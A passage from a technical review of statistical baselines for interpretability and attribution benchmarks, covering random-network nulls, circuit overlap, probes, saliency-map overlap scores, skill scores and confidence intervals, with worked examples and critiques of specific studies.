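| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
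| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The circuits from two different word-frequency bands have an IoU of 0.366, which is about 26 times the chance level, although they differ in nearly half of their edges. The relevant baseline for judging whether word frequency changes the circuit is the overlap between two runs on the same band, which is only slightly higher at 0.385. Most of the difference between circuits from different bands therefore also appears between repeated runs on the same band.

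Further experiments supported this reading. Edges found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands almost as much as on their own. When the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, the same procedure did detect different circuits.

Random edges can also be too weak a null when researchers compare a circuit with an answer key. Merullo and colleagues (2024), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that the circuits for two different tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared about 78% of their most important heads. A method could therefore match much of an answer key by finding heads that many tasks use. A better control is to score the answer key against circuits that the same method finds for other tasks, much like scoring an image's target against maps made for other images.

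### The same method on a random network

All of these nulls keep the trained network. A stronger null is to rerun the whole method on the same network with random weights, where nothing it finds can come from training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had not corrected for the large number of tests they ran.

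The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, after randomizing all its weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level, though a correction for multiple tests should remove them. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. The probe predicted the reviews' sentiment better than guessing, probably because a random network's activations still contain information about the words it received, and words such as "awful" predict a negative review.

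The proposed test has three steps. Researchers first run their method on the trained network and record its score. They then create *B* copies with random weights and run the method on each. Finally, they calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any *B*. Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value of 0.048. At the 5% level, up to one random network in 20 would still pass, so it is too strong to claim, as the paper does, that no dead-salmon results can remain if the null randomizes all the weights.

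The researchers tried the test on three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks each time:

| Property and model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Part of speech, BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers are better, and the effects are much smaller |
| Location of named places, Pythia-160M | Far better, even before the first layer | The final layers are better |

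For the third probe, the null model kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word before the first layer, and randomized everything after them. Using the embeddings alone, the probe explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38% after the random layers but stayed slightly above the embeddings' level after the trained layers. Much of the apparent world map was therefore already in the embeddings, and the later layers added a little.

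A hundred networks can be too few here as well. With a Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers, a layer could reach significance only with at least 239 networks.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a different control for probes, called a control task. Every word gets a random but fixed label, and the same kind of probe learns to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorizing which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang called the gap in accuracy between the real task and the control task selectivity. A control task shows how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorization. Probing a random network instead shows how much could come from the input and the architecture.

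The random-network test is harder to apply to circuits. A random network isn't trained to favor the right answer, so the denominator of the faithfulness formula is close to zero and the ratio means little. CircuitKIT marks such scores as invalid. Measuring the distance between the circuit's output and the network's avoids the division, but if a random network gives nearly the same output for every input, an almost empty circuit will look faithful. Randomizing only some layers, or using a partly trained network, may work better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists both as options but tests neither on circuits.

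### Features from sparse autoencoders

Heap and colleagues (2025) applied the random-network null to sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They found features that looked interpretable in untrained transformers. As with probes, some of these features may only track particular words in the input.

A feature's description can be accurate, and score well above the usual chance level of 0.5 ROC AUC, even if training did not produce the feature. For claims about what a model has learned, the chance level should instead be the score of features from a random network, found and described in the same way. If 70% of a trained model's features had good descriptions and 60% of a random network's did, the 70% alone would greatly overstate the effect of training.

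The model's own neurons are another useful baseline. A second part of MIB tests whether a feature corresponds to a specific variable in a proposed account of how the model solves a task. Researchers change the feature and check whether the output changes as the account predicts. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, while a method trained with knowledge of the variable did best.

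*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports substantial improvements from methods that used non-linear functions to find the variable. Such flexible methods particularly need to be compared with a null based on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) showing that this kind of analysis can produce explanations even for random networks.

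### When a random network does just as well

The main objection to using random networks as a null is that they can contain real structure. A random network's activations carry information about its input words, so when a probe decodes parts of speech from them, the result is real. A finding can therefore be true even if it doesn't beat a random network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this for its own results. It warns against concluding that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of that information is already in the word embeddings and survives random layers. Its answer to the objection is that "different nulls answer different questions", so researchers should report which one they used:

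| Question | Suitable null |
|---|---|
| Can a probe read this property from the layer at all? | Guessing, or always giving the most common label |
| Could the probe have memorized the labels? | A control task |
| Did training add anything? | A fully random network |
| Did the layers after the embeddings add anything? | Trained embeddings followed by random layers |
| Is this circuit better than an arbitrary one? | Random connected circuits of the same size |
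| Is this circuit specific to the task? | Circuits for other tasks |

The reply is convincing as long as researchers match their claims to the null. The sentiment experiment supports the claim that a probe can read sentiment from every layer of BERT, but not that BERT learned to represent sentiment in those layers, because random networks did about as well.

It doesn't rule that claim out either. The trained model's advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, and a more sensitive experiment might detect it. Reporting the size of that advantage, with its uncertainty, would be more informative than reporting a pass or fail.

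## Does an above-chance overlap show what the model uses?

An overlap score corrected for chance can show that a map locates the target better than guessing would, but not that the model uses the target. The score only compares the map with an annotation, and neither of them measures what the model relies on.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A classifier trained on these images will learn to use the cross. A map that wrongly highlighted the tumour would score well against an outline of the tumour, while an accurate map, which would highlight the cross, would score badly. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change part of the image and see whether the model's output changes.

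### Two heart-ultrasound models

Han and Kim ran this kind of test on a video transformer and a convolutional network that estimate ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Both models read 32-frame clips. The overlap score is precision on a 7 × 7 grid, with an expert's tracing of the ventricle as the target. Chance is the average score of random maps, 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children.

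To measure how much the model depended on the ventricle, they replaced it in every frame with pixels sampled from the rest of the ultrasound image. Painting it black would have added a conspicuous shape that might have affected the model's output. As a control, they replaced an equal number of cells outside both the ventricle and the region the map had flagged. They also replaced the flagged cells outside the ventricle, in case the model used something there.

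| | Transformer, adults | Convolutional network, adults | Convolutional network, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, as a multiple of chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, as a multiple of the control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Cases where neither the ventricle nor the flagged region mattered | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap in those cases, as a multiple of chance | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
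| How well overlap predicts dependence on the ventricle (ROC AUC) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

On adults, the two models' overlaps differ by 18%, but the ratio that measures dependence on the ventricle is three times as high for the convolutional network as for the transformer. In 62% of the transformer's cases, replacing either region made no real difference to the prediction, yet the maps for those cases overlapped the ventricle almost as much as the maps for its other cases.

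The last row of the table shows whether the cases with the highest overlap are also those where the model depends most on the ventricle. For the transformer, overlap predicts this no better than chance. Overlap is also misleading for comparing age groups, because it is higher for children even though the dependence is lower. Overlap puts the two models on adults in the right order, but not all three settings, contrary to what Han and Kim write.

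Random variation in the replacement pixels doesn't explain these results. When Han and Kim repeated the replacements with fresh random draws, the reliability of the measured effects was between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The annotation isn't the main problem either, because the transformer used the flagged region but not the ventricle in only 3.3% of cases, and the convolutional network did so in only 4.8%.

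The test has limits, some of which Han and Kim acknowledge. The replacement keeps the local brightness but destroys the structure, so a model that uses only the position of the dark area would count as not using the ventricle. So would a model that gets the same information from the surrounding muscle. The control cells are also scattered, while the ventricle is one connected block, and replacing a block may do a different amount of damage than replacing scattered cells. A block of the same shape elsewhere would be a better control.

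### A discrepancy in the overlap figures

The transformer's overlap of 3.55 times chance doesn't match the paper's other numbers. The transformer's raw overlaps in three training runs were 0.465, 0.520 and 0.505, which average 0.497. Dividing that by the chance level of 0.164 gives 3.03. Getting 3.55 would require a chance level of 0.140, which the paper doesn't report. If only the transformer's figure is wrong, the convolutional network's lead in overlap is 39% instead of 18%, still far short of threefold.

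The threshold supports the same conclusion. It flags the top 30% of each map, or about 15 of the 49 cells, and precision can't exceed the target size divided by the flagged fraction. Precision can therefore be at most about 3.3 times chance, whatever the size of the ventricle. All three printed multiples are above this limit, while 3.03 is below it. If a map is exactly zero over most of the frame, the threshold could flag fewer cells, and the multiple could then exceed 3.3. That may explain the convolutional network's figures, because Grad-CAM often produces such maps.

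If 3.03 is right, the transformer's maps reach about 90% of the highest overlap that 15 flagged cells allow. This leaves little room for overlap to show a difference between models, while the dependence ratio has no upper limit. Comparing 18% with a factor of three therefore exaggerates the contrast. The ceiling on raw overlap also rises with the size of the ventricle, so ranking cases by raw overlap partly ranks them by ventricle size. That could be one reason overlap predicts dependence so poorly. The high overlap in the 62% of cases where neither region mattered is stronger evidence, because it doesn't rely on comparing the two scales.

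### Two frames out of 32

The experts traced the ventricle in only two frames of each clip, so a natural test is to replace it in just those two frames. When Han and Kim did this with the transformer, its estimate of ejection fraction moved by 1.73 percentage points, compared with 1.82 for the control. In 95% of cases, neither the ventricle nor the flagged region mattered. But replacing the ventricle in all 32 frames had twice the effect of the control, so a researcher who ran only the two-frame test would wrongly conclude that the model does not use the ventricle.

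The other 30 frames still showed the ventricle, and the model could estimate the ejection fraction from them. If removing a region has no effect, the model may not use that region, or it may get the same information elsewhere. The number of frames replaced therefore has to appear next to any such result.

### Deletion tests and overlap rank maps differently

Han and Kim's experiment tests the target, while a deletion test checks the map. It removes the parts of the image that the map ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. Kuturin and colleagues ran a deletion test on the 200 edited photographs they had used to score localisation. They blurred regions in the order given by each map, then subtracted the result for a random map.

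| Map | Advantage over noise in the deletion test (95% interval) | Pixel average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.360 |
| Ensemble of region-based maps | 0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) | 0.466 |
| Pooling decomposition | 0.045 (0.019 to 0.073) | 0.138 |
| Central blob | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | 0.462 |
| Edges | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | 0.380 |

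Occlusion does much better than the blob in the deletion test but has much lower overlap. Pooling decomposition, which divides the detector's output among image patches, does better than noise in the deletion test, although its overlap is below noise's 0.170. The ensemble does well on both measures.

The blob's average advantage is nearly the same as that of pooling decomposition, but its interval is much wider and includes zero. The blob's failure on this test therefore doesn't show that the middle of these photographs is irrelevant to the detector.

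The result also depends on the detector. With this one, 12 of the 15 attribution methods beat noise. An earlier version of the detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no method beat noise on those photographs. Its output was almost always strongly negative, so there was little evidence of editing for the maps to show. On fully synthetic images, two of 13 methods beat noise with the earlier detector, but Kuturin and colleagues point out that chance alone would produce about two successes in 26 tests.

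The way the test fills deleted regions matters too. On the earlier detector, occlusion, which blurs one superpixel at a time, scored 0.755 below noise when the test used blur and 2.359 above noise when it used the average colour. Both intervals include zero. With the average colour, it beat noise on only 53 of 120 photographs, so a few extreme cases produced the positive average. The difference looks more like an unstable measurement than a real reversal. Kuturin and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on the later detector, where filling with blur may favour occlusion because occlusion also uses blur.

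Deletion tests also need uninformed controls. Domeniconi and colleagues examined Average Drop, which multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the classifier loses. A map with a value of 0.5 at every pixel except two scored about as well as real attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, probably because a photograph at half brightness is still easy to recognize. The same map scored low on ROAD, a stricter test that removes pixels in order of importance, from both ends of the ranking, and fills the gaps with a blend of their surroundings.

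### Low overlap is ambiguous too

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, scored five attribution methods on 11 image classifiers. They flagged as many pixels as the target contained, so the score expected by chance is the target's share of the image. On chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, that share averages 1.4%, or a chance score of about 0.014, and the scores ranged from 0.009 to 0.033. Most of the classifiers were fairly accurate, with a ROC AUC between 0.80 and 0.87.

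They suggest that the classifiers may rely on something outside the annotated regions. That is possible, but the scores would be the same if the classifiers did use those regions and the maps were poor. Replacing the annotated region, as Han and Kim did, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The study's highest scores came from photographs of pets, where the target covers 29.7% of the image. Nearly all the classifiers were almost perfect on these photographs, but most overlap scores were between 0.30 and 0.40, not far above chance. A second score in the study makes Grad-CAM look better than it is, because the paper gives a baseline of 0 for maps with no negative values. This score averages the share of positive values inside the target and the share of negative values outside it, so a flat positive map would score half the target size, or about 0.15 on the pets. Grad-CAM scored 0.155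 to 0.225 on them.

### Do higher-scoring maps help people?

In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether overlap scores predict how useful a heatmap is. They showed 320 lay participants a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbation. Others saw a heatmap from an object detector that did not use the classifier, or three similar training images.

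On ImageNet photographs, participants were right 72.4% of the time without an explanation, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 73.9% with extremal perturbation and 72.1% with the heatmap that ignored the classifier. The differences among the three heatmaps weren't statistically significant. With the similar training images, participants were right 76.1% of the time. On photographs of dog breeds, none of the explanations raised average accuracy.

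The researchers then took 150 correctly classified photographs from each collection and compared the maps' scores with the accuracy of the people who had seen the maps. The strongest correlation was 0.22, for the IoU of Grad-CAM maps on ImageNet, where the pointing game reached 0.21. The correlations for extremal perturbation, and for Grad-CAM on dogs, were between −0.12 and 0.07.

As few as two people judged some photographs with a given kind of map, so accuracy on a single photograph was noisy, which would make any real correlation look weaker. The study also measured whether the maps were useful to people, not whether they were accurate about the classifier. An accurate map might still not help someone who can't tell two dog breeds apart.

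### Planted evidence

Overlap is a fairer test when the model can't solve the task without the target. Domeniconi and colleagues built such a task by placing six kinds of coloured shape on crowded *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds. Every kind of shape appears on the same range of backgrounds, so the background doesn't help to identify it. Their classifiers reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, so they must have used the shapes, and a map that highlights the background is wrong. Real photographs rarely allow this conclusion because the background can help to identify the target. Some birds, for example, usually appear in front of trees.

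A classifier that needs the shape may not need all of it. It could recognize a triangle from one corner, and an accurate map of that corner would miss most of the target. Some of the shapes are outlines. The empty middle of an outlined square helps distinguish it from a filled one, but that middle probably counts as background in the answer key.

Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, used the network's structure to get a stronger guarantee. They studied networks that predict a direction, such as where someone is looking, by outputting a vector and discarding its length in a fixed final step. Separate branches of the network process the two halves of each test image. One half determines the vector's direction and the other determines only its length, so nothing in the second half can change the prediction.

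The score is the share of the map's total absolute value that falls on the relevant half of the image, and chance is 0.5. Grad-CAM applied to the raw vector scored 0.498 for directions in a plane and 0.281 for directions in space. These low scores do show that the maps were wrong, because the other half could not affect the prediction. A corrected version, which counts only changes in direction, scored at least 0.9996 on both.

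The size of the failure depends on the artificial setup, though. When a single network processed both halves, the original and corrected Grad-CAM maps differed by at most 0.007. The target is also half of the image, so a high score shows that a map highlights the correct half, but not that it highlights the important pixels within that half.

Most planted tests derive their answer keys from the data, but a trained model may find a solution that the designers didn't expect. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that answer keys derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only with handcrafted models, because equally accurate trained models can use different features. Handcrafting a model removes the doubt about what it uses, but a method that works on a small handcrafted model may still fail on a large trained one.

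Researchers can also check what the trained model uses before scoring the maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. They plant words in the training data as shortcuts, verify that the trained model uses them, and then test whether attribution methods rank those words near the top. Words that people mark as evidence can't replace this check because they show only what a person would use.

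*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds its answer key from the model's behaviour. It extends FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. A part's importance is the change in the model's output when that part is removed to reveal the background behind it. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so the edited pictures aren't unfamiliar to the model. The answer key describes what the model does even if the model is often wrong, which matters because one of the classifiers has an F1 of only 0.63.

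Removing one part at a time has the same weakness as replacing two frames out of 32. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a bird, removing either one changes little, and both are marked as unimportant in the answer key. Removing parts in combination would reveal this redundancy. Six parts give only 64 combinations per bird, so a complete check is feasible in a synthetic benchmark.

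## How should a benchmark report its results against chance?

Researchers can adjust a score for chance in several ways, and the choice can change which of two results looks better. They can subtract the chance level from the score, divide the score by it, or rescale the score so that chance becomes 0 and the best attainable result becomes 1. They can also count how many standard deviations separate the score from the average random result.

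### Four forms of the same result

The example map flags 400 pixels, and 200 of them fall on the 400-pixel object, so its precision is 0.50 against a chance level of 0.04. The last two columns show the maximum of each form for a score that can reach 1 on any target, such as relevance mass.

| Form | Formula | Example map | Limit at *t* = 0.02 | Limit at *t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | score − chance | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
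| Ratio | score / chance | 12.5 | 50 | 2 |
| Skill score | (score − chance) / (best attainable score − chance) | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
| z-score | (score − chance) / standard deviation of random scores | 48 | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

The ratio of a score to chance favors small targets. When the CLEVR-XAI target grew from one object to all of them, Grad-CAM's relevance mass rose from 0.09 to 0.32. Its difference from chance rose from 0.06 to 0.16 and its skill score from 0.07 to 0.19, but its ratio to chance fell from about 3.5 to 2 because the maximum possible ratio dropped from 38 to 6.

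The limit is lower still in *READ*'s test on instructional videos, where the annotated step fills about half of the clip. On the smallest model, the paper's method puts 0.606 of its positive score inside the step. That is only 1.2 times chance, but the maximum is about 2, and the skill score is 0.21.

Subtracting chance from the score creates the opposite bias, in favor of small targets, because a higher chance level leaves less room for improvement. A perfect map scores 0.98 above chance when the target covers 2% of the image, but only 0.50 above chance when it covers half.

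A z-score measures the strength of the evidence, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. *READ* compares two versions of its method on 2,000 clips by revealing and hiding image patches. The versions scored 0.433 and 0.420, a gap of 0.013, or 10.6 standard errors. With 200 clips, the same gap would have been about 3.4 standard errors.

On a single image, the z-score also grows with resolution. Storing the example image and map at 200 × 200 pixels instead of 100 × 100 adds no information but doubles the z-score from 48 to 96, because the formula counts each pixel as separate evidence. The choice of null affects the z-score even more. The example map's z-score is 2.9 when the null is 20 × 20 patches placed at random inside the frame.

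*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports z-scores for a probe that predicts the locations of named places. The word embeddings alone beat guessing with a z-score of about 100, and the final trained layers beat random layers with a z-score of about 25. Yet the z-score of 25 corresponds to a modest gain, from about 38% of the variation explained to a little over 45%.

Percentiles don't require the random scores to follow a bell curve. The example map beats about 96% of the random patches. But a percentile can't distinguish between two methods that both beat every random draw. Against scattered pixels, the example map and a perfect map would get the same percentile.

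### Skill scores in other fields

Meteorologists have used skill scores for decades. *Forecast verification*, a reference page on judging weather forecasts, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, generally an unskilled one such as random chance. For rain probabilities, a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). A perfect Brier score is 0, so the formula becomes:

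skill = 1 − Brier score / Brier score of the reference

If it rains on 20% of days, forecasting 20% every day gives a Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster who scores 0.12 therefore has a skill of 0.25. The constant forecast already uses knowledge of the local climate, much as a central blob uses the tendency of photographers to centre their subjects.

Statisticians use the same formula to compare two ways of sorting items into groups. The Rand index is the share of all pairs of items that both groupings treat alike, either together in both or apart in both. Random groupings agree on many pairs too, so Hubert and Arabie corrected the index in 1985:

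adjusted Rand index = (Rand index − expected Rand index) / (1 − expected Rand index)

The expected value comes from random groupings with the same group sizes. Han and Kim cite this index as an established solution for overlap scores inflated by chance, although they report ratios themselves. The index wouldn't suit attribution maps because it ignores which group is which, so a map that flagged everything except the object would score 1.

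Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, applied skill scores to attribution maps in climate science. They trained two networks to recognize the decade of a simulated map of annual temperatures, then compared attribution methods with a uniformly random map. The skill score is 1 − score / random score for measures where 0 is perfect, and (score − random score) / (1 − random score) for measures where 1 is perfect.

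One of Bommer and colleagues' tests used a rectangle in the North Atlantic as the target, because cooling there is a recognized feature of climate change. No method had a skill score above 0.33. They call these scores low and suggest that the rectangle's size or location was a poor choice. But the rectangle covers only about 4.3% of the grid, so a skill score of 0.33 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.36, more than eight times chance. Although most of the highest-scoring cells lie outside the rectangle, far more lie inside it than random placement would explain.

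Putting every measure on one scale can also lead readers to make false comparisons. On one of the networks, the skill scores for robustness, meaning how little a map changes when the input changes slightly, were between 0.85 and 0.93. The random baseline for robustness is easy to beat because a random map redrawn for every input is extremely unstable, and a map that never changed would have a perfect skill of 1. The high scores therefore don't show that the maps are better at robustness than at localization.

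### How the threshold changes the ratio

Genomics researchers compare sets of positions along the genome, such as the places where two proteins bind, and often use IoU under the name Jaccard index. Salvatore, Rand and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Jaccard*, compared it with the Forbes coefficient, which is observed overlap divided by expected overlap:

Forbes coefficient = *N* × shared positions / (size of first set × size of second set)

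Here *N* is the length of the genome. Of 36,046 pairs of real datasets ranked by each measure, only 21 were in the top 100 of both rankings. IoU tended to rise with the size of the datasets.

Salvatore and colleagues recommend choosing a measure based on how the datasets were produced. If a dataset is an incomplete record of real events, with a constant share of false entries, the average ratio doesn't depend on the dataset's size. If it comes from a threshold on a continuous signal, the ratio rises as the threshold gets stricter.

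A flagged region comes from such a threshold, so its ratio depends on the cut-off. These are four cuts through the example ranking, with a skill score that uses the most hits possible at each cut as its ceiling:

| Pixels flagged | Hits | Expected by chance | Ratio | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 4 | 20 | 0.79 |
| 400 | 200 | 16 | 12.5 | 0.48 |
| 1,200 | 300 | 48 | 6.3 | 0.72 |
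| 2,500 | 360 | 100 | 3.6 | 0.87 |

Both forms change with the fraction flagged even when the ranking stays the same, so neither makes results at different flagged fractions comparable. For thresholded signals, Salvatore and colleagues propose the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how strongly two normally distributed variables would have to correlate to produce the observed table after thresholding. It fits an attribution benchmark poorly because an object's outline isn't a thresholded signal.

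Dividing by the wrong maximum also distorts results. *Genome-wide enhancer annotations differ significantly in genomic distribution, evolution, and function* divides IoU by what it calls the maximum possible value, the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the union. But the union depends on the observed overlap. The true maximum is the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. For the example map, the paper's formula turns an IoU of 0.33 into 0.50, although an IoU of 1 was attainable. The formula gives the share of the smaller set that lies in the other set, with no correction for chance.

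### One model, two age groups

The choice of form reverses a comparison in Han and Kim's heart-ultrasound study. They report the convolutional network's overlap as 4.20 times chance for adults and 4.71 times chance for children, and write that on overlap alone the model looks better grounded on children. Multiplying each ratio by its chance level recovers the raw scores:

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
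| Chance level | 0.164 | 0.124 |
| Ratio | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Raw overlap | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Difference | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Skill score, if the ceiling is 1 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Only the ratio favours the children, whose smaller ventricles lower the chance level.

These skill scores assume that a perfect map would score 1, but that may not hold under the paper's threshold rule. The ventricle covers about eight of the 49 grid cells for adults and six for children, so a map that flagged the full 30% of cells could reach an overlap of at most about 0.54 for adults and 0.41 for children. Both recovered scores are higher than these limits, so unless a published figure is wrong, the maps must usually have flagged fewer cells, at most about 12 for adults and 10 for children.

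Which group scores higher also depends on the number of flagged cells. If the maps flagged ten cells in both groups, the ceilings would be 0.80 for adults and 0.61 for children, and the skill scores would be 0.82 and 0.95. If the maps flagged six cells or fewer, the ceiling would be 1 in both groups and adults would lead, with children overtaking them at about seven cells.

When the flagged set is larger than the target, precision can't exceed the chance level divided by *q*. The skill score is then (ratio − 1) / (1/*q* − 1), so at a fixed *q* it ranks results in the same order as the ratio. When the flagged set is no larger than the target, precision can reach 1, and the skill score and the ratio can rank results differently. Han and Kim's figures therefore don't show which age group has the better overlap, but the average number of flagged cells in each group probably would.

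### Measuring chance and averaging over images

Han and Kim recommend measuring the chance level by scoring random maps with the same code, instead of assuming it equals the target's area. Measuring accounts for details such as their rule that a grid cell counts as ventricle if the tracing covers more than 20% of it, which enlarges the target.

But one set of random maps gives a noisy estimate of the chance score. *READ* tested whether the highest-scoring frame fell inside the annotated step. Its random control scored 0.503, 0.443 and 0.520 in the comparisons for the three model sizes, although noise doesn't depend on the model and the expected score was about 0.50 each time. On the mid-sized model, the paper's method scored 0.533, which is 0.090 above the printed control but only about 0.03, or roughly one standard error, above the expected score.

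The order of the steps matters when researchers average over images. Suppose a benchmark contains one target that covers 2% of its image and one that covers 50%, and two methods get these relevance masses:

| | Small target | Large target | Average of the ratios | Ratio of the averages | Skill score from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Method X | 0.20 | 0.50 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 0.12 |
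| Method Y | 0.06 | 0.95 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.33 |

Method X wins on the average ratio because its score of ten times chance on the small target outweighs everything else. Averaging a skill score for each image can instead give too much weight to missed large targets. The skill score can't exceed 1, but a map that misses the target completely gets −*t* / (1 − *t*). That is −0.02 for a target covering 2% of the image and −9 for one covering 90%, so missing the larger target can cancel nine perfect results.

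A safer procedure is to calculate the chance level and ceiling for every image, average the scores, chance levels and ceilings separately, and compute a single skill score from the three averages.

Benchmarks should also report results by target size. Kuturin and colleagues' ensemble tied with the central blob overall, but the comparison came out in opposite directions for small and large edits. The researchers fixed their size groups in advance, so they couldn't choose boundaries that favored their method.

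A benchmark should apply the same rule for failed cases to its methods and its controls. When Kuturin and colleagues scored every edit the detector missed as zero, the ensemble's pixel average precision fell from 0.466 to 0.200, and that of noise fell from 0.170 to 0.060. Comparing the ensemble's 0.200 with the original 0.170 for noise would make the ensemble look only slightly better than noise, although it scored more than three times as high under the same rule. The benchmark should also report the number of usable maps. One version of Grad-CAM produced blank maps for seven of the 200 photographs, and another standard method produced only blank maps because of a software incompatibility.

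### Intervals and repeated comparisons

A confidence interval should reflect the number of independent cases. Kuturin and colleagues resampled whole scenes because their 368 edited photographs come from 217 scenes. They averaged the results within each scene, then drew scenes at random with replacement and recomputed the overall average 2,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages formed the interval. Resampling scenes instead of edited photographs widened the intervals by 5% to 64% without changing any ranking. Reducing the sample size by a factor of about 2.7 would also widen an interval by 64%.

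To compare a method with a control, researchers should subtract the control's score from the method's score on each image before resampling, since both are scored against the same target. If they report a skill score, they also need to recalculate the chance level in every resample.

Resampling images doesn't capture differences between training runs. Han and Kim trained their video transformer three times, and the standard deviation of its overlap across those runs was 5.7% of the mean. They recommend instead reporting the ROC AUC for predicting which cases depend on the ventricle. Its standard deviation was 0.7% of the mean, so they call it eight times more stable.

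But the chance level of a ROC AUC is 0.5, and the three values were between 0.508 and 0.515, so chance accounts for nearly all of the mean. As a percentage of the average margin above chance, the variation is about 30% for the ROC AUC and 9% for overlap. The ROC AUC hardly varied because it stayed close to chance in all three runs.

When a benchmark tests many methods, some will succeed by luck. In Kuturin and colleagues' deletion test, 12 of 15 methods beat noise, judged by 95% intervals. If no method had a real advantage, an average of about 0.4 methods would beat noise by chance, so the overall finding is safe. Results for individual methods near the threshold are less certain. A Bonferroni correction for 15 comparisons requires 99.7% intervals, and with 2,000 resamples, only about three resampled values fall beyond each end of such an interval, too few to place the ends reliably.

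Picking the method with the highest score also biases that score upward. If 15 methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the top scorer would on average land about 1.7 standard errors above their true level. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the winner on half of the images and reporting its score on the other half. If a method is given its best score across 19 thresholds, each random map should be given its best score across 19 thresholds too.

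Ecologists already have tests for overlap between sets. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* provides free software and exact, approximate and resampling-based tests of whether two species share more sites than chance would explain. These tests would probably suit neuron descriptions better than images, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

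### Competing recommendations

Advice on reporting ranges from a plain table to tests against several nulls:

| Source | What to report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *READ*'s tables | Raw scores, with rows for noise and a central blob | Readers have to make the correction themselves |
| Bommer and colleagues | Skill score against a random map | A weak null and an assumed ceiling of 1 |
| Han and Kim | Overlap with measured chance, and the effect of replacing the target, with its control and reliability | A ratio to chance hides the ceiling |
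| Kuturin and colleagues | Lead over the best trivial control, with an interval | A small sample can hide a real lead |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Tests against explicit nulls, with uncertainty and the scope of the claim | A p-value doesn't show the size of an effect |

These recommendations differ mainly on whether the headline number should include the correction. Foody's advice to leave accuracy uncorrected suits readers who want to know how many flags are wrong, but readers who compare benchmarks or groups of images also need the chance level. A report can serve both by giving the raw score, the chance level and the highest attainable score, because readers can calculate the difference, ratio or skill score from those three numbers. A ratio alone isn't enough to calculate the other two.

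Kuturin and colleagues set the strictest pass mark, but they treat it as a minimum. A map can pass without being a faithful explanation, and a failure means only that the map showed no advantage at that sample size. They also want a lead in the deletion test to hold under more than one way of filling deleted regions.

Most of this takes little extra work. Measuring chance only requires scoring some random maps, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several of its nulls, such as shuffled labels, need at most one extra run of the model. The paper recommends that researchers state their nulls, uncertainty and scope, but doesn't require every paper to use its formal notation. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

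### A model report

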